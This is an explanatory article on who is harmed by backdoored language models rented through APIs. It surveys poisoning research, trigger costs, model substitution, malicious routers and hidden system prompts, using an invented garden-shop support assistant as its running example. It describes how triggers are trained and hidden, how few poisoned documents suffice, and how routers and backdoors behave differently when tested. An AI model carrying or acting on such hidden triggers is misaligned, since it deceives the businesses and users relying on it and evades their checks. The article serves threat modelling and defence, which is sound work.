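# Who is harmed by a backdoored language model served through an API

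## What a backdoored language model is and who stands between it and its users

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, and then produces output an attacker chose. The trigger can be a word, a writing style, a topic, a date or some other condition. Many businesses that use language models don't have their own copy of the model. Instead, they use an API (application programming interface), through which their software sends text over the internet to a company that runs the model and gets text back.

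A company that runs the model can already read every request and rewrite every answer with ordinary software, so it is unclear why it would hide a trigger in the model. If an outsider planted the trigger earlier and now types it into a chat window, the bad answer appears on the attacker's own screen, and it is hard to see who is hurt. Why an attacker would use a backdoor, and whom it would harm, depends largely on who trained the model, who runs it, whose text goes into it and what actions its output can lead to. Research papers are often vague on these points, a criticism *MetaBackdoor* (2026) makes of earlier work.

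### Trigger and payload

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, teaches a small model to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the question includes a wrong guess. But some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger", and their target answers are changed to agree with the user's guess. When a user asks the resulting model for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, it answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger", in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito.

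The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement with a wrong guess is the payload. In a real attack, the payload might be a link slipped into a reply, a flaw in program code, or private data sent to an outside address. The model's everyday answers give no hint of the phrase. Guessing it is also nearly hopeless, because a model of this kind has a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) and a trigger can be several tokens long.

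Most backdoors sit in a model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training adjusts, but they can also sit in the files that travel with the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) considers both an adapter, which is a small add-on set of weights, and a concealed system prompt (standing instructions that software places before the user's text) in the model's configuration. Both count as backdoors here because they change what the model does when a trigger arrives. Malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads a model file is a different problem. In a February 2026 security post, Microsoft classes it as ordinary malware, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, is also different because it works on a model nobody has tampered with.

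### How a backdoor gets in

The training procedure itself need not be unusual. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the attacker's objective in one line:

$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; - \sum_{(x,\,y)\, \in\, D_{\text{clean}} \,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the answer the model should learn to give, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to that answer. The clean set pairs ordinary inputs with good answers, and the poisoned set pairs inputs containing the trigger with the answers the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to make all of these answers as probable as possible.

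Poisoning means slipping crafted examples into a model's training data. Without those examples, $D_{\text{poison}}$, the training is standard fine-tuning. The poisoned share can be small. In their main experiments, Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, about 1%. This matters for assigning blame, because a company can run the training honestly, with its own code on its own machines, and still produce a backdoored model if someone else supplied a few of the examples.

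### Three numbers that describe a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The unchanged accuracy helps hide the backdoor, since an owner who saw the model get worse would start looking for the reason.

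Attack success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because each team decides what counts as success. Khilar counts cases where the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. Iwahana and colleagues, whose backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, count every triggered request that the model does not refuse. They detect refusals by matching keywords in 99 test answers.

The remaining measure is the false-trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produce the payload. Yang, Lin and colleagues proposed a narrower version of it in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021), after testing a film-review classifier whose trigger was a long sentence about seeing the film at a cinema with friends. The full sentence flipped the verdict in 96% of cases, and a fragment that any reviewer might write flipped it in 94%. Microsoft found that a partial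 or garbled trigger often works in language models too, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough.

Yang and colleagues measured the false-trigger rate only on such near misses. The rate on general-purpose queries is more useful to someone running an application. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that, across 5,000 such queries, one-word triggers went off by mistake on 0.8 to 1.2%, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3%.

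Those look like tiny figures, but attack success rate is a conditional number. Researchers measure it by putting the trigger into every test input, whereas in a live application the trigger may hardly ever turn up. If $q$ is the share of messages that contain it, then

$$\text{share of messages that produce the payload} = q \cdot \text{ASR} + (1-q) \cdot \text{FTR}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and FTR the false-trigger rate. Suppose an application handles 10,000 messages a day and one of them contains the trigger. With an attack success rate of 95% and a false-trigger rate of 0.3%, the payload appears about once because of the attacker and about thirty times by accident. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to care about false triggers at least as much as about success. The 0.3% is also only as good as the sample of ordinary queries behind it. If the trigger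 words happen to be common in a particular trade, an application serving that trade would see many more accidents. The value of $q$, meanwhile, depends on who or what brings the trigger into the input, and no test of the model alone can supply it.

### What an API hides from its customer

Unlike someone who downloads a model, an API customer cannot open its files, and this rules out some of the more promising ways of looking for a backdoor. Khilar's method reads trigger tokens out of the weights and needs both the suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from. Microsoft's scanner also needs the model files, and the company lists its failure to work through an API as a known limitation. The customer is left with control of the prompt, as Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*.

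Customers can't see the training data either, and often lack even a general description of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and lists training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. The drop may overstate the decline in disclosure, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Even at the earlier score, a customer would struggle to find out whose text went into a model.

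The provider may also add instructions of its own. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), the developer Simon Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and getting the right answer, although he had not supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instructions had been added to the hidden ones without replacing them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer asked for a way to turn the date off, because it conflicted with the dates in his test prompts and he could no longer tell how the model would do on the real task. Adding a date is not malicious, but customers who cannot see or remove the hidden text have to trust the provider about what else it contains.

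Customers also cannot be sure which model is answering. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, point out that customers of a hosted service have no independent evidence that the provider trained the model as agreed, or that the agreed model produced a given answer. A dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model, build in a bias or plant a backdoor. Jin and colleagues assume such a provider in order to design a defence against it, so their paper offers little evidence about how providers behave. But because customers cannot verify which model is answering, the results of an earlier test may not apply to the model they are using now.

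The provider can see much more of the customer's system than the customer can see of the provider's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a hosted provider receives the customer's prompts, files and metadata, and possibly the traffic to and from the customer's other software.

### The parties, in one invented case

An online garden tool shop might use a rented model to run a support assistant that answers shoppers' emails. When an email arrives, the shop's software sends it through the API along with the shop's system prompt and the relevant order record. The model may return a draft reply, which staff can check, or a tool call, which is output that software executes as an action. The shop lets the assistant send emails and issue small refunds without approval. The model's input can also include text from couriers and suppliers, who write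 to the same address, and from product reviews that the assistant looks up on the shop's website.

| Party | Who it is in the shop's case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | A firm that sells collections of old support conversations | Some of the examples in the training data |
| Maker | A company that took a model with open weights (files published for anyone to download, change and run) and fine-tuned it for customer service | The weights and the files shipped with them |
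| Provider | A hosting company that runs the maker's model and answers API requests | Which model runs, any hidden instructions, and the answer that goes out |
| Middleman | A routing service that forwards each request to whichever host is cheapest that day | Where the request goes, and whether request and answer pass through unchanged |
| Integrator | The shop, including the developer who built the assistant | The system prompt, the records the assistant can see and the tools it can use |
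| End user | A shopper asking about a late parcel | The text of the shopper's own messages |
| Third party | A woman whose brother ordered her a pair of shears as a present, so that her name and address are in the order records | Nothing |

Real arrangements often involve fewer parties than this. OpenAI is both the maker and the provider of its GPT models, and a shop that buys from it directly has no middleman. But there can be far more data suppliers than the table suggests. If the maker gathers text from the public web, anyone with a web page could be a supplier, usually without knowing it.

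The table has no row for the attacker, who may be one of these parties, a dishonest employee of one of them, or an outsider who has broken into a system or deceived someone involved. "The user" is also ambiguous. It usually means the shop in papers about model hosting and the shopper in papers about chatbots, although the two have different things to lose and very different abilities to protect themselves.

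### Where the idea came from, and what has changed

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with a simpler case, involving only a user and a trainer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a user who pays an outside trainer to produce an image classifier and accepts it only if it scores well on images the user has held back. The paper's backdoored road-sign classifiers were nearly as accurate as normal ones on clean images, but they misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small added sticker as speed-limit signs.

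In that scenario, the trainer needs a trigger because the user will test the model before accepting it, and the trainer has no further control over it after handing it over. The same user holds the weights, runs the acceptance test and suffers the damage. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, found that most of the backdoor research he surveyed had adopted this threat model, even as the field moved from images to text.

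Earlier work on backdoors fits a rented language model poorly. Kandpal and colleagues observe that it assumes a model with one task and one fixed way of running it, whereas a general-purpose language model does whatever its prompt tells it to do, and a few providers supply many applications. Someone who plants a trigger in the garden shop's model may never have heard of the shop. The same trigger is present in every other application built on that model, each with a system prompt the attacker has not seen and tools the attacker can only guess at. The old user's three roles are also split among different parties. The provider holds the weights, the shop does what testing it can, and the person harmed may be a shopper or the woman with the shears.

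So the BadNets scenario does not carry over unchanged, and a threat model for an application like the shop's has to work through the chain again. The questions below are ordered so that each answer narrows the possibilities for the later ones.

1. Who could have planted a trigger in this model?
2. What would a trigger gain for an attacker who already runs the model?
3. Who or what brings the trigger into the model's input?
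4. Does the application inherit the trigger, or does something between the original model and the finished product disable it?
5. When the payload appears, who loses what?
6. How much can an integrator test or limit with nothing but API access?
7. Who pays for the damage, under the contracts and under the law?

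## Working out who could have planted a trigger

An attacker can plant a trigger through a model's training data, its training run, its finished weights or the copy that answers requests. Different parties control each of these, and five positions account for most of the ways an attacker could do it. The positions differ in the access an attacker needs beforehand and in what the attacker can still do once the model is in service. The second difference matters because an attacker who no longer has any access to the model may have to rely on someone else's text to activate the trigger.

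| Position | Access it needs | What the attacker still controls once the model is in service | Whom the attacker deceives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | A way to get examples into the training data, such as selling a dataset, publishing web pages or writing examples on contract | Nothing in the model, only text that the attacker can publish or send like anyone else | The maker |
| Maker | None beyond its ordinary work | Later versions of the model, and everything in the last row if it is also the provider | The provider, or the integrator where maker and provider are one company |
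| Insider or intruder at the maker | Permission, or stolen credentials, to change the data, the training code or the weights | Whatever that access still allows, and nothing once it ends | The maker |
| Republisher of altered open weights | A copy of the weights and a rented graphics processor | The download page and any later updates | The provider that downloads the altered copy |
| Provider | None beyond its ordinary work | Which model runs, any hidden instructions, every request and every answer | The integrator |

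The table leaves out the middleman, such as a router, because it never has the weights. A router can rewrite text passing through it, or send the garden tool shop's requests to a host with a backdoored model, but someone in one of the five positions must have already planted the trigger in that model.

### Attackers who supply data

A data supplier knows the least about its target. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the model's structure or weights. The victim in this scenario is a developer who is short of data, finds the poisoned set online and trains on it.

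Someone can supply poisoned training text without ever dealing with the model's maker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, treats the public web as the main route for such text. It draws on earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Carlini's group also bought expired web addresses that training datasets were likely to draw on and filled them with its own content. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples could also introduce poisoned text, though Souly and colleagues note that there has been much less research on how practical this is.

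*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker who plants the trigger through websites instead of supplying data. A maker can produce training examples by letting a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use software tools, and recording what it does. Someone who owns a few of those websites can hide instructions in the pages along with the trigger. The teacher follows the instructions, the recording pairs the trigger with the malicious action, and the maker trains a new model on the recording. Vetting the firms that sell data would not catch this, because the maker collected the poisoned examples itself.

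An integrator can also introduce a backdoor unknowingly by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. Besides the models they trained themselves, Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and gets a customised model without holding the weights. If the garden tool shop fine-tuned a rented model on old support conversations that a dishonest seller had poisoned, the shop would be the last party to modify the model, but also the first one deceived. The provider would then be running a backdoor that neither it nor the original maker had helped create.

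### Makers, intruders and republishers

A maker that wants to plant a trigger controls the whole process and needs nobody's permission. Unlike a republisher, it can also prevent others from comparing the suspicious model with a clean original. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that this comparison fails if the group that trained the model only ever uploaded the backdoored version. Khilar's method fails for the same reason.

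In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg gives an example in which the model's maker is the suspect. An imaginary company runs a public chatbot and hosts the model on its own machines because it cares about data security and believes that hosting gives it more control. But another firm trained the model, with data and methods that the company never saw. Despite its care, the company is the first party the maker deceives, before anyone uses the chatbot. In Goldberg's demonstration, the trigger was a request to summarise the day's meetings, which office workers might type without an attacker's involvement.

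A model backdoored by an insider or intruder at the maker looks the same from outside as one the maker backdoored on purpose. If somebody raises an alarm, a maker that an intruder has deceived has good reason to search its records, withdraw the model and warn its customers, while a dishonest maker has good reason not to. A contractor can also have the access needed to plant a trigger. In another scenario from the survey by Yang, Xiang and colleagues, a developer that lacks computing power uploads its data and training plan to an outside platform, and an attacker who secretly controls the platform changes both.

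Boisvert and colleagues cite precedents from ordinary software. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's own product updates. The xz-utils backdoor of 2024 came from a contributor who had spent years earning a maintainer's trust. In both cases, people received the compromised release from a legitimate supplier through an official download.

Republishers take a model with open weights, change it and upload the result under a new name, which is normal and mostly harmless. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference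 in the weights is not evidence of malice. A dishonest republisher could also attribute the difference to a small improvement in quality or to rounding errors from compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, as *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* suggests. According to Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, people who adopt fine-tuned weights often check little beyond a leaderboard score.

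Checking a model file's cryptographic hash is a fairly good defence against republishers. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, by flyingpenguin, argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so anyone who insists on the hash of the official release never loads it. The garden tool shop never has the file, so it relies on its provider to check the hash. The check also doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the official release.

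### The provider as attacker, and the provider as first victim

Suppose the hosting company behind the shop's assistant unknowingly downloads a customer-service model that a stranger has altered. The stranger can't see the shop's requests, can't tell whether the trigger has ever activated the backdoor, and can't repair the trigger if later fine-tuning weakens it. The hosting company is best placed to help. It can compare the model's weights with the official release, run a scanner that needs the files, search its logs for the payload, and replace the model for all its customers at once.

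Now suppose that the hosting company altered the model. The weights could be identical to those produced by an outside attacker, and the shop would see the same API, model name and answers. But the host would be checking weights it had changed, so a clean scan or logs from the host would be weak evidence that the model is safe. The host could also change the model again at any time.

A provider may be the attacker or the attacker's first victim. These are different threat models, and a safeguard against one can be useless against the other. Asking the provider for the hash of the model it runs is sensible if the provider may have made a mistake, but a dishonest provider can send the right hash and run something else. Jin and colleagues assume a dishonest provider, while Goldberg assumes a host that has been careful and still got a bad model.

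A similar mix-up runs through a 2026 dispute. The security company Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), argued that publishing a model's weights does little to make it trustworthy. Analysts can take an ordinary program apart and fully describe what it does, but they can't come close to that with a language model. flyingpenguin answered that an audit is impossible without the weights, and that the customers with most to fear are those who rent a model through an API, where the provider can swap the weights without anyone noticing. Both arguments can be right, because Semgrep's mainly concerns businesses that run a model somebody else made, while flyingpenguin's mainly concerns businesses that can't see what they are renting. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) accepts both worries, noting that hosted models require trust in the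 provider and that local ones may still be malicious if an untrusted party trained them.

Some cases fall in between. If a single employee of the hosting company plants the trigger, the company is a victim, but it can't trust its own servers, and its managers may be reading logs that the attacker has edited. The company would still want to help, unlike one that had planted the trigger itself.

The number of customers at risk can also depend on whether the provider acted on purpose. A provider that has loaded a backdoored model by mistake serves it to everyone who asks for that model. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a compromise at a major provider could spread to thousands of businesses, because so few companies supply so many others. A provider acting on purpose can send the backdoored version to only one customer.

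### What it costs to plant a trigger

Until recently, researchers studying attacks on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. That makes large models look safe. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the numbers in its weights). If an attacker plants $N$ documents with an average of $L$ tokens each in the training data of a model with $P$ parameters, then

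$$\text{poisoned share of the training data} = \frac{N \cdot L}{20 \cdot P}$$

A model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens. If an attacker needed to plant 0.1% of that, a figure from earlier research, it would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average of 1,680 tokens each in the study by Souly and colleagues. The number of documents would grow in proportion to the model's size.

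Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

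The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless payload. The test compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

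The same pattern held for other payloads. In one experiment, a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples in its training. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

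This is strong evidence that having more clean data in the training set does not dilute a backdoor, at least within the range of the study, but weaker evidence that an outsider could backdoor a commercial model today. After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a helpful and safe assistant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. When they continued training the German-switching model on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They also leave open whether a more complicated payload, such as making an assistant take a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more examples. Their largest model is about a ninth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI gives away.

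A data supplier's main expense is getting a few hundred documents past whatever filtering the maker does, and nobody has estimated what that costs. The prices reported in the news are for a republisher, who already has the weights and runs the training.

The most detailed of these tests is by Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada works for AISLE, which sells AI security tools and ran the test itself. He took five open-weight models, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and trained a small adapter for each. The trigger was a whole context, so the model had to recognise that the code it was given belonged to Linux. The payload was one extra line that prints a harmless message. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor, for about $30 of computing. In tests on 941 prompts, every model added the line to every piece of Linux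 code and to nothing else, and still fixed the bug it was asked to fix.

The "nothing else" claim is based on 328 prompts. If an event doesn't occur in 328 tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, by the usual rule of thumb. At that rate, an application that handles 10,000 messages a day would have dozens of accidental activations. Mada's result is still impressive, because half of those prompts were about other projects in the same programming language, including other operating systems.

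Other demonstrations needed similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes backdooring a model with fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics processor. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model that behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal login credentials.

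Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, ran the test that got the most press. The details come from news reports that trace back to The Register. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. It could, so she then tried to plant a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. She called the result "a proper backdoor," according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*.

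The figures of ten and 250 are hard to compare because Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished model, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents went into pretraining, mixed with billions of tokens of other text. The press reports also don't include a false-trigger rate, which matters because a model that wrote the flaw into everybody's code would be just as easy to make and much easier to catch.

None of the dollar figures includes the cost of getting anyone to use the model. An attacker who has spent $30 on an altered copy of a popular model has only a file on a website. It won't reach the garden tool shop unless a hosting company chooses it over the official release, or over thousands of other altered copies. A maker, or an insider at a maker or a provider, already has users, so cheap training adds little to what they could do before. It helps most when an attacker has no reputation to lose and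 no audience yet.

### What has turned up in models people use

The best-known finding about a widely used model comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights. CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model programming tasks, added irrelevant details to some of the prompts, and counted how often the resulting code had serious security flaws. The rate was 19% without such details and 27.2% when the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

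This looks like a trigger, since DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when the prompt contains politically sensitive words, but the numbers don't look much like those of a deliberate backdoor. Mada's adapters went from 0% to 100%, whereas adding the Tibetan detail raised DeepSeek-R1's share of flawed programs from 19% to about 27%. Someone who set out to sabotage Tibetan software could have built a far more effective trigger for very little money. The rates alone can't settle the matter, however, because a patient attacker might want a faint effect for deniability.

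CrowdStrike's researchers doubted that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They thought it more plausible that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line had accidentally produced the effect, by teaching it to associate certain words with something negative. If they are right, nobody in the table of positions planted anything. The shop would still get worse code whenever one of those words came up, which is a reason not to make a threat model depend on finding a culprit.

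Deliberate attacks on the sites where people share models are common, but most of the documented ones use malicious code rather than a trigger in a model's weights. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for AI agents. Some of them "open backdoors", in the older sense of giving an intruder remote access to a computer. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the software security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* describes a fake OpenAI release, found by the security firm HiddenLayer, that fetched an attacker's code when someone set it up. The malicious part was in files beside the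 weights, and HiddenLayer then found six more entries with nearly identical code.

These cases show that strangers can pass off tampered models as official ones, so a republisher could plant a trigger in the weights, but they don't show that anyone has. Mada writes that this "has already happened in the wild", but his example is PoisonGPT, which researchers uploaded as a demonstration. The other backdoors described above are also demonstrations. None of these accounts identifies an API customer harmed by a deliberately planted trigger.

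That is less reassuring than it sounds. Malware scanners look for code, so they would miss a trigger in the weights. An integrator who saw the payload in one answer out of thousands would probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability. Even a suspicious integrator would have to find the trigger again, get someone with the weights to examine them, and then work out which of the five positions the trigger came from. CrowdStrike had the weights and a trigger it could repeat at will, and it still couldn't say for certain why the model behaved as it did.

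## What a trigger adds when the attacker already runs the model

Suppose the company hosting the garden tool shop's model is dishonest and wants some shoppers to receive a link to a fake payment page. A few lines of ordinary software on its own server would do this better than a trigger trained into the weights. The software could check for a shopper's name, the shop's account number or the date, and add the link to the model's answer before sending it. It would act every time the condition held and at no other time, whereas a trained trigger misses some inputs and activates by mistake on others. It could also use facts that never reach the model, such as which customer is paying for the request. The host could change the link the next day, or delete the code if somebody started to investigate. A trigger takes longer to set up, changing it requires more training, and the evidence stays in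 the weights.

A host doesn't need a trigger to cause subtler harm either. It could give the shop worse or slanted answers by sending the shop's requests to a different model or adding a sentence to the hidden instructions. A backdoor therefore seems redundant for an attacker who already runs the model, so a threat model in which the provider is the attacker needs to include a reason for using one.

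### What providers and middlemen can change without a trigger

In model substitution, a provider sells access to one model and answers with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family and a fine-tuned variant of the advertised one. The fine-tuned variant could contain a backdoor, but most substitution probably happens because a cheaper model saves money.

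A provider can also use the cheaper model selectively. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that uses it for only a fraction of requests, which no single response would reveal. If the fraction is 10%, a customer who sends 200 test requests should get about 20 substituted answers to study. The same test will not detect substitution that the provider limits to somebody else's account.

Some hosted models differ from the ones customers think they are buying. A 2025 audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, cited in *AgentProv* (2026), tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that answer API requests) for Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 had a different statistical pattern from the published model's. *AgentProv* also reports that a provider's hidden instructions can make an endpoint fail this kind of test even when it serves the advertised model, so these results don't prove fraud.

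The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without the official regional limits and don't document where they send the requests. The services' addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. The team tested three of the services by fingerprinting, which means asking a model a fixed list of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services advertised GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

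Some of the 11 mismatches may not be cheating. The fingerprinting was wrong 4% of the time in trials on endpoints whose models the team knew. Four of the 11 also pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. But a correct match didn't guarantee the same performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, against 84% through Google's own API.

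Some middlemen have gone further and inserted malicious code. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a private key belonging to the researchers to take cryptocurrency.

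Two routers also had what Liu and colleagues call adaptive evasion triggers. The evasive attacks they describe include delivering the malicious version only under certain conditions, much as a backdoored model does, but these routers did it with ordinary software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that if a router alters a coding agent's tool call, the agent runs the altered version with the developer's own permissions.

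By contrast, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, confirmed no injected code in 3,332 answers from 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. However, their prompts involved no credentials worth stealing, and they didn't execute any tool calls, so an attack that waits for either would not have been triggered. They also tested only relays that published their prices and took cards or PayPal, which would have excluded many of the services that Liu's team tested.

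Even so, nine of the 20 relays did worse than the official API on knowledge questions for at least one model. Seven of those nine were among the ten cheapest relays, though the difference between the ten cheapest and the other ten narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls when the request had switched tools off, but 24 of them came from one relay, and none recurred when the team repeated the tests. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request, and at least one of them charged for the extra tokens. These could come from a hidden system prompt or from padded billing.

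Changing a model's instructions takes even less effort. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change required no retraining, and it was so clumsy that users noticed it the same day.

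### Where a trigger still has an advantage

All of these methods require the attacker to control something at the provider or a middleman when the harm occurs. A trigger works without that control, as long as someone or something puts it in the input. It also leaves traces in different places.

| Method | What the attacker must control when the harm occurs | Where an investigator could find it |
|---|---|---|
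| Software that edits requests or answers | The provider's or middleman's server | Source code, change history and server logs |
| Altered hidden instructions | The stored system prompt | The prompt and its change history |
| A substituted model | The choice of which model answers | The hash of the loaded file, and routing records |
| A trigger in the weights | Nothing at the provider | Training data, records of the training run and the weights |

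A trigger is most clearly useful to an attacker when the model runs on somebody else's machines. Neither a maker that gives its weights to an independent host nor a republisher can edit the host's software, so the objection that a trigger is redundant doesn't apply to them. It applies only in part to a maker that runs its own API and also lets cloud companies host the model. That maker could attack its own customers through its server software, but it would need something in the weights to reach the cloud companies' customers.

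Passing the customer's tests before purchase is a weaker reason to use a trigger. It applied in the BadNets scenario, where the customer tested a file and then kept it. An API provider can pass the same tests by serving a clean model during the trial and changing it later. It may not need to wait, because it may be able to tell who is testing. Wu and colleagues assume that a relay's behaviour may depend on whether it recognises a test.

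The case for a trigger is stronger if something prevents the provider from swapping the model later. Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worries about an attacker with access to a company's servers replacing the legitimate weights with poisoned ones. He recommends signed records of how a model was trained and regular checks of the running weights against a reference hash. A provider bound by such checks couldn't quietly change the model after a customer had accepted it. But a hash check misses a trigger that was there from the start, so better proof of which model is running would make it more attractive to hide something in the weights.

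A trigger also leaves no suspicious code on the server for colleagues or auditors to find, which helps the attacker only if someone inspects the code. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified. Someone running a service alone has no colleagues to check the code and probably no auditor, and might as well edit the answers directly. In a large company, other engineers may review changes to the server's code, and the attacker would need an innocent explanation for a line that adds links to one customer's answers.

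Hiding the attack in the weights avoids that review. Banerjee writes that poisoned training data can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model," and some backdoors are provably undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. But whoever manages the training data might notice the attack. Evidence is also harder to remove from the weights than from a server log, especially if other people have copies of the weights.

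This trade suits an insider whom the company would stop if it knew. An engineer who prepares training data may have no access to the servers that answer customers, and so can change the answers only through the weights. The trigger also keeps working after the engineer has left. An insider who can edit the system prompt has an easier option, but the Grok episode shows how quickly a careless edit can be discovered. Even an executive who could order a change might want to hide it from the staff who would have to make it.

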